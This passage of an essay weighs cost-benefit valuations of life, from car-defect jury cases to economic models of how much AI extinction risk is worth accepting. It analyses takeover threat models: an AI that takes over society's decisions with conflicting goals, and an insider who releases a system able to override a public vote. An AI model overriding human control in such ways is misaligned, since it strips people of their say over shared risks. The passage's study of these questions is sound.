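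General Motors (GM), like Ford, put too low a price on a life. In 1973 one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, also used $200,000 a life and calculated that preventing all fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. He added that a human death "is really beyond value, subjectively". In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fire that burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu, though a judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. The victims' lawyers had argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank for $8.59 per car. Using a VSL of $7 million, typical of the research at the time, Viscusi calculates that moving it was worth $77 per car.

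So a proper price would have led both companies to build safer cars, but it might not have satisfied the jurors. One of them complained that people were "just like numbers" to GM, and that would have been just as true if GM had valued a life at $7 million instead of $200,000.

### Mock jurors and corporate arithmetic

Viscusi lists 11 punitive awards of at least $100 million in motor-vehicle cases, and in five of them the jury heard about a company's risk analysis. One was a $250 million award against Chrysler over a door latch that the company could have improved for 50 cents a vehicle. An appeals court later overturned the award. The list includes only awards this large, so it can't show how often jurors saw such an analysis and weren't bothered by it.

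In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) used an experiment to isolate the effect. He gave 489 jury-eligible people a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. The company had decided not to spend $40 million, or $400 a car, to prevent ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision, and participants then said whether the company should pay punitive damages and how much. A follow-up with 206 people tested two more accounts, which appear in the last two rows of the table.

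| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 a life, from court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million a life, NHTSA's value at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

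The company that valued life almost four times as highly faced an award nearly three times as large. Viscusi suggests that jurors anchored on the company's number. They may have reasoned that if the company valued a life at $3 million and still did not fix the car, the penalty had to be well above $3 million. A company that copied the regulator's method therefore did worse than one that had never analyzed the risk.

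Viscusi treats nearly all of this punishment as a mistake, because the repair cost $4 million per life saved and the official value of a life was $3 million. But he also says that research at the time typically put the value at $7 million. At that value the repair was worth making, and jurors who thought the company had done wrong were right about the car, whatever their reasons. His comparison between groups is more convincing, because the car and the deaths were the same in each and only the company's reasoning differed.

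MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the result but disputes Viscusi's explanation that jurors suffer from hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that it was more predictable than it was. Every group in the experiment knew about the deaths, so hindsight can't easily explain why one group awarded ten times as much as another. Viscusi also did not measure whether jurors who read about an analysis thought the accident more likely. MacCoun thinks that risk analysis may conflict with ordinary ideas of blame. California law offers some support for those ideas, because punitive damages in a case like Grimshaw's depended on "conscious disregard" of the danger. A company that has calculated the number of deaths can hardly claim it was unaware of them. The calculation could also show that the company took the danger seriously, but jurors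 did not give it credit for that.

Later work gives mixed guidance on what would help. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions he had designed to produce efficient awards. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, he found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did. Lempert criticised a related study by Viscusi and Reid Hastie in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, and according to MacCoun, that study's data show about as much hindsight bias in judges as in jurors. The experiments also tested individuals, whereas real jurors deliberate. Groups seem slightly less prone to hindsight bias, but in other experiments deliberation made awards larger and more erratic.

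### Money against a life, and one life against another

The psychologist Philip Tetlock offers a broader explanation for the anger. People treat some values, such as life, love and justice, as sacred and regard exchanging them for money as a taboo trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 127 students recruited from political groups about two kinds of deal. On a seven-point scale, the students' moral outrage averaged 2.68 for ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and 4.48 for deals in things like human organs, votes and adoption rights. Libertarians hardly minded the second kind, while socialists also disliked many of the ordinary purchases.

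In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In one version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries to attract good doctors. In the other, the only available liver could go to Johnny or to another sick boy, a choice that Tetlock and colleagues call a tragic trade-off. The director decided either quickly or after long thought.

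| Choice and outcome | Average outrage (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: director keeps the money | 5.41 |
| Money or Johnny: director saves Johnny | 2.45 |
| Another boy or Johnny: director saves the other boy | 3.81 |
| Another boy or Johnny: director saves Johnny | 3.72 |

Johnny dies in both the first row and the third, but participants were much angrier when the alternative to saving him was money rather than another child. They thought better of the director for deliberating at length when he had to choose between two children, but worse of him when the choice was between a child and money. They were angrier at a director who saved Johnny after agonising over the $1 million (3.43) than at one who saved him at once (1.51). This may explain why a careful memo can harm a company more than a hasty decision, since the memo records how long the company thought about the money.

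Philosophers call two values incommensurable if nobody can measure them on one scale. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish the ordinary difficulty of comparing unlike things from the deeper objection that "to compare is to destroy", meaning that making the comparison damages one of the values. For example, someone who works out how much money a friendship is worth becomes a worse friend by doing so.

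That argument is persuasive for friends and parents, whose role is partly to refuse such offers. It is weaker for a carmaker or an AI developer, which deals with millions of strangers and has to stop adding safeguards at some point, whether or not it states a price. The libertarians' answers also suggest that the reaction depends partly on a person's politics. Outrage alone therefore can't prove that life and money lack a common scale, though it does show that people will punish a company that offends their sense of what it owes them.

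The hospital's $1 million would probably have saved lives too, through better equipment and doctors, but the participants read only about the spending. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a tragic or routine one. Viscusi's most successful scenario similarly presented a choice between lives and money as a choice between lives and other lives. Jurors learned that earlier studies had led to stronger doors and better stability, and that the company had chosen other changes that "might save more lives at less cost". The scenario changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

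An AI developer could describe its decisions in the same way, provided the description was true. In the home-repair example, human review would cost $5 million a year and prevent 0.1 deaths. Spending the same money on five filters for other products, each as good as the assistant's first one, would prevent three deaths. A developer that bought the filters would have a good answer to a grieving family's lawyer, but if it kept the $5 million as profit, a jury would probably see its talk of saving other lives as an excuse.

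### Taking safety away

Customers also seem to mind losing protection more than never having had it. In a survey Viscusi describes, shoppers would pay $1.04 more for a bottle of insecticide that cut their risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When researchers offered a discount on a bottle that raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, 77 percent refused to buy it at any price, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. Per unit of risk, even those willing to buy wanted almost 14 times as much to accept an increase as shoppers would pay for a reduction.

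Viscusi would still use the ordinary VSL for defects unless someone can show that the difference is more than an overreaction to new risks. But some of the difference may be reasonable. A buyer who learns of one defect has reason to wonder about others, and people who especially dislike risk have had no chance to avoid the product. An AI developer that loosens a filter to save money should therefore expect a stronger reaction than one that never installed one, even if the remaining risk is the same.

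Polls give only a rough idea of how the public would judge AI companies. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, so most people are willing to give up something for safety. But Gallup did not say how long the delay would be or how many people the rules would protect, so the answers don't imply a VSL. They also don't show how people would react to a developer that published both numbers. Viscusi's design would work well for testing this, with a chatbot's crisis safeguard in place of the car's wiring.

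### Numbers that nobody writes down

If analyzing a risk makes the penalty larger, a company's lawyers have reason to prevent the analysis. In 2014 GM began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position, cutting the power and possibly disabling the airbags. Regulators published a GM memo that told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast" in their reports. GM's 315-page investigation of the failure did not mention any safety study of the switch.

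In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. Using the $9.1 million VSL then in force, Viscusi values the 13 deaths that GM first acknowledged at $118 million, and the 50 that the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted by January 2015 at $455 million. Acting earlier would have cost far less. In 2005 a GM manager estimated that a better switch would cost 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for machinery, which comes to about $1.6 million for all 1.4 million cars in the first two recalls.

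Viscusi argues that GM stopped studying safety because juries had punished it for doing so. He admits that nobody has established the link, and the company had other motives for keeping quiet, such as avoiding the cost of a recall. Juries can't be the only cause of such secrecy, since Europe's rules for medical devices also encouraged companies to hide their cost calculations.

An AI company has the same incentive. The families suing OpenAI rely heavily on what its systems had already detected, and a spreadsheet showing the cost per death prevented for a safeguard the company had rejected would be an obvious exhibit. A developer could protect itself by recording only each safeguard's computing bill and number of refusals. Its managers would then see these drawbacks but not the harm prevented, so they would tend to adopt too few safeguards.

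### Protecting companies that use official values

To remove that incentive, Viscusi proposes a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. The company would have to follow the government's procedures for cost-benefit analysis and use the Department of Transportation's VSL. If the analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but the victim's lawyers could not introduce it. If the company left out a feature that was worth its cost, the analysis would have no protection. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the regulator for approval.

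The proposal would have given Ford no protection for its memo, because $200,000 was far below any acceptable VSL. Viscusi would also raise the penalties for companies that fail to act. When a company might escape detection, he would set the total as follows:

Total penalty = deaths × VSL ÷ probability of detection

With a 1 in 10 chance of detection, GM's 13 deaths would have cost it $1.18 billion, but the largest fine the law allowed was $35 million.

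The safe harbour is a reasonable idea for cars, because regulators can check a company's estimates against decades of crash data. For AI, the VSL is often the least uncertain number in the calculation, as it was for the biological misuse filter. A developer could use the approved VSL, assume that a filter would stop very few attackers, and obtain legal protection for leaving the filter out. It could also run the analysis several times and keep the version it preferred.

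Regulators could prevent some of this by requiring companies to file the analysis before release, with the range of estimates and the evidence for each. Victims would need access to the underlying test results even if the cost calculation stayed out of court. No American regulator yet has the role for AI that NHTSA has for cars, so somebody would first have to decide which agency would check the numbers.

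Britain encourages written analysis differently: ALARP puts the burden of proof on the company, so having nothing on paper counts against it. An American court could do something similar, without any new protection, by treating a missing analysis as evidence of carelessness. Viscusi's results suggest that jurors would not do this unprompted, since one of the two smallest awards in his experiment was against the company that had analysed nothing.

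## Accepting some extinction risk for longer and richer lives

Ford's only reason to skip repairs that would have prevented deaths was to save money. Developers of advanced AI can cite broader benefits, because a system powerful enough to endanger everyone might also cure diseases and make people many times richer. Several researchers have tried to calculate how large a chance of extinction those benefits would justify.

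### One chance in three

Before Charles Jones worked on how much to spend on AI safety, he asked how long society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. He did so in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which became a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his first model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Both numbers are illustrations. An imaginary planner, who wants the greatest expected wellbeing for the whole population, keeps the AI running until

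value of a year of life = yearly growth ÷ yearly extinction risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption to Americans today, based on a value of about $250,000 per year of life and average annual consumption of about $40,000. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. The planner stops when the value reaches 10 years of consumption.

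How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With a curvature of 1, known as logarithmic utility, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar. With a curvature of 2, doubling cuts that value to a quarter, and with a curvature of 3, to an eighth.

| Curvature | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
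|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Under logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises by 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold. Raising it from 6 to 10 takes four of these steps, or a 55-fold increase in consumption. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long at a risk of 1 percent a year is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. With a curvature of 2, the value of a year of life rises roughly in line with consumption, so the planner stops much earlier. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on under any of the three curvatures.

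### Why longer lives raise the accepted risk

In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to use AI, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk society would accept.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
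|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2, wellbeing in any year has an upper limit. If death counts as 0 and a year at today's American consumption counts as 6, that limit is 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore improve a year of life by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that anyway. The gain from halving the death rate isn't limited in this way, because it gives people more years, each worth at least 6.

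On the same scale, the whole discounted future is worth 325 per person without AI, 341.7 with faster growth, and 458 with faster growth and longer lives. The planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent (1 − 325/341.7) for faster growth alone and up to 29 percent (1 − 325/458) for both. Longer lives alone would justify 26 percent. A summary of Jones's lecture by Markus' Academy, a Princeton seminar series, describes this as trading off "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

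The 29 percent figure depends on a doubling of life expectancy that Jones assumes for the sake of argument. It also applies only if the dangerous system is the only way to get the medicine. If narrower and safer AI could deliver half the improvement, the planner should count only the other half as a benefit of taking the risk.

### A limit of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a far stricter limit on acceptable risk. (P(doom) is AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) In their model, an AI takes over society's main decisions and raises growth from 1.75 percent a year to as much as 30 percent, but everyone dies at once if its goals turn out to conflict with human wellbeing. With a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner goes ahead only if the chance of such a conflict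 is below 0.28 percent. Their text misprints this figure as 0.0028 percent, but their table is correct.

The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after that date makes up about 0.28 percent of the value of the future.

The limit falls steeply as the curvature rises. The last two columns of this table follow from the published results and inputs.

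| Curvature | Published limit | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Curvature affects both sets of limits, but it affects the published ones much more because there it also changes how much life is worth. Growiec and Prettner give zero value to life at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an average American, the minimum would be little more than a dollar a year. Today's incomes are so far above it that, with a curvature of 1.5, people already have 99.5 percent of the value that life would have with infinite wealth. If the minimum were a more realistic fiftieth of today's consumption, or about $1,100 a year, the limit would be about 9 percent.

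At 430 years' consumption, one year of an average American's life is worth more than $20 million, which is more than the US Department of Transportation's VSL for all the years a person has left. The 0.28 percent limit is therefore much too strict for anyone who thinks official values are roughly right.

AI's extinction risk may exceed even the looser limits. More than half of 1,580 AI researchers surveyed in 2024 saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). A 10 percent risk would be acceptable with a curvature of 1.5 but not with 2. Economists estimate curvature from how people save and work when their incomes change by ordinary amounts, which is poor evidence about 30 percent growth. Growiec and Prettner call the use of such utility functions for existential risk "uncharted territory".

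### Bostrom's risky surgery

All these planners must take the risk now or refuse it forever. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) adds the option of a pause to Jones's model. Timing is the main subject of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI far more capable than humans. He now compares building such AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

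Suppose that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching at once raises the average person's life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

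The 97 percent limit comes from valuing a year in the distant future the same as next year. With a 3 percent discount rate, Bostrom's equations give a limit of about 44 percent. Aversion to risk lowers it further. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

He also works out how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Another year of work then lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. The average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, but this matters only in the 80 percent of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss from waiting is also about 2 points. This is marginal balancing, with both the gain and the loss measured in years of life. In this simple model,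 the best delay is zero for risks below about 19 percent, eight months for a 20 percent risk, and a little over nine years for a 50 percent risk. Discounting at 3 percent lowers the threshold for waiting to 15 percent and lengthens the two delays to about two and a half years and eleven years.

In a more detailed version, the most useful pause comes after the system exists but before its full release, when researchers can test the system itself. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

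Bostrom is right that refusing the technology also has victims, and an analysis should count the deaths that would continue without it. But his calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist. In what appears to be his own reply to critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online version of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct. The paper also states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Critics have still read it as a case for haste. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 could himself lose by a long delay, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*).

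### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

A wider sum would count everyone's wellbeing equally, including that of future people and perhaps of AI systems. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that this utilitarian thinking is common among influential people at AI companies and endangers humanity. If AI systems can be happy, vast numbers of them could each turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently than a person does. Philosophers call such beings utility monsters. Maximising this impartial total would favour giving them all resources, and the loss of humanity would hardly affect the total.

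Willingness to accept extinction risk can be dangerous even if nobody wants extinction. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in charge of society. An employee who believes AI systems would create far more wellbeing might see the vote as a disaster and release a system capable of overriding it, accepting some risk that people would die out. Hendrycks therefore calls utilitarian influence an "insider threat". He cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is Critch's impression, not a survey result, and Hendrycks accepts that the prominent figures he names may not endorse extinction.

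A utilitarian can reply that an AI that kills everyone might have no wellbeing of its own, so the loss would be total. Concern for future generations is also usually a reason for caution. Jones's results partly support this reply. In his scenario of infinite consumption with a curvature of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the accepted risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because longer lives also mean a larger population in every future generation. One favourable assumption about medicine can therefore make an impartial planner accept a very high risk of extinction, which is the kind of reasoning Hendrycks fears.

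As an alternative, Hendrycks suggests weighting other people's wellbeing by how closely connected they are to the person deciding. That fits how parents treat their children, but it is a poor rule for a developer whose product endangers strangers worldwide. His argument that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future is stronger, and it holds whatever moral theory the group accepts.

### Values without a common scale

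All these calculations also assume that one scale can measure everything at stake. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, not just in different amounts. For example, they use tools, respect strangers and love their children. A price suits things that people value for their use. When a parent takes a dangerous job for extra pay, they may be acting more from a duty to support their family than from a view of what their own life is worth. On that account, economists who estimate a VSL from wages misinterpret their evidence.

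The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling apply similar ideas to regulation in *Priceless* (2004). They object that analysts measure what people pay to avoid small risks and then treat the result as the price of a death, even though nobody can buy the right to kill someone for $6 million or any other sum. They also object to discounting, which can make many deaths in the distant future look trivial.

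Things can still be compared without a common scale. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who edited *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), distinguishes lacking such a scale from being incomparable. No unit measures the creativity of both Mozart and Michelangelo, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless painter. Similarly, a developer doesn't need an exchange rate between lives and money to see that it should buy a $1,000 filter that would save 100 people.

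Closer cases are harder. Someone may be unable to choose between a safe life of ordinary length and a gamble on a much longer one. If the two options were exactly equal, adding a week to the longer life would decide the choice, but for most people it would not. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. A calculation with a single VSL would always rank one above the other, which would be falsely precise. ALARP fits Chang's view better than marginal balancing does, because it requires only a judgement of whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, which people can often make without an exact scale.

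Cass Sunstein, who defends official dollar values for life in *Valuing Life* (2014), replies that regulators who refuse to name a price still set one through their decisions. A regulator who requires a $5 million safeguard that saves one life, but rejects a $50 million safeguard that would also save one, has acted as if a life were worth between $5 million and $50 million.

Anderson's followers can accept the arithmetic but deny that it shows what anyone values. A parent who buys a $40 bicycle helmet instead of a $400 one has not put a price on the child's life. Even so, a company can use the implied figures to find where moving money from one product to another would save more people. Sunstein's reply therefore shows that a developer cannot avoid trade-offs by leaving out the numbers, but it does not prove that life and money can be measured on the same scale.

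### The people who never agreed

Patients sign a consent form before risky surgery, but nobody has asked the world's 8.2 billion people about superintelligence. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, then personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI causes extinction within a decade.

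This objection would stand even if everyone agreed on how to measure life and money and Bostrom's figures were correct. Showing that a gamble is in people's interest doesn't mean they have agreed to it. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against their will does wrong, however good the odds are.

Individual consent can't be the rule for a risk that everyone shares, because one person's refusal would block deployment for everyone. A ban would also bind people with terminal illnesses who would gladly take the chance. Elections and legislatures can at least give the people at risk a say. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and chief executives will decide instead, under pressure from competitors. They think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and that a utility curvature of 1 or less partly reflects how such people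 would choose. In their published figures, replacing the careful planner with one who has logarithmic utility, which is a curvature of 1, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to 45 percent.

### Who gains and who loses

A risk that most people had voted for could still be unfair to some of them. In Jones's first model with a curvature of 2, people with half the average consumption would accept an extinction risk of about 11 percent, and people with average consumption would accept about 4 percent. People with twice the average would accept none, because a year of their lives is already worth 13 years of their consumption, and the planner stops accepting risk at 10. But the model doesn't ensure that the poor would receive their share of the growth. If most of it went to the owners of AI companies, poorer people would bear the same risk for much less benefit.

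The risk worth accepting also depends on age. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with nine years left would gain on average from a launch with a risk below 69 percent, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25 percent. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay.

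Those who gain from an ordinary risk can often compensate those who lose. Compensation for a risk of extinction would have to come before the launch, and no developer has offered the public such a payment.

### Counting only lives

Bostrom's basic calculation contains no money, and most of the risk that Jones's planner accepts for longer lives has little to do with consumption. This removes much of the objection that the risks and benefits can't be compared, because both are measured in years of life. Trading life for life may also provoke less anger than trading life for money, as Tetlock's participants were more forgiving of a hospital director who chose between two children than of one who chose money over a child.

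Part of the measurement problem remains. Bostrom's later models weight years by their quality, which still requires a common scale for very different kinds of life. Jones's model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though he notes that many people would consider them different.

Counting lives does not account for consent. In a standard example from moral philosophy, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the visitor's organs. This would save more lives than it would end, yet almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it, because the visitor has not agreed.

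The unfairness can also become worse. Bostrom notes that his risk of extinction could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The 97 percent limit would then allow a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and give each survivor 1,400 years, since the average would be 56 years instead of 40. Bostrom does not propose this, but counting total life-years gives it the same value as a gamble in which everyone has a 4 percent chance of survival. A rule that limits the risk to each person, as HSE's does, would forbid both.
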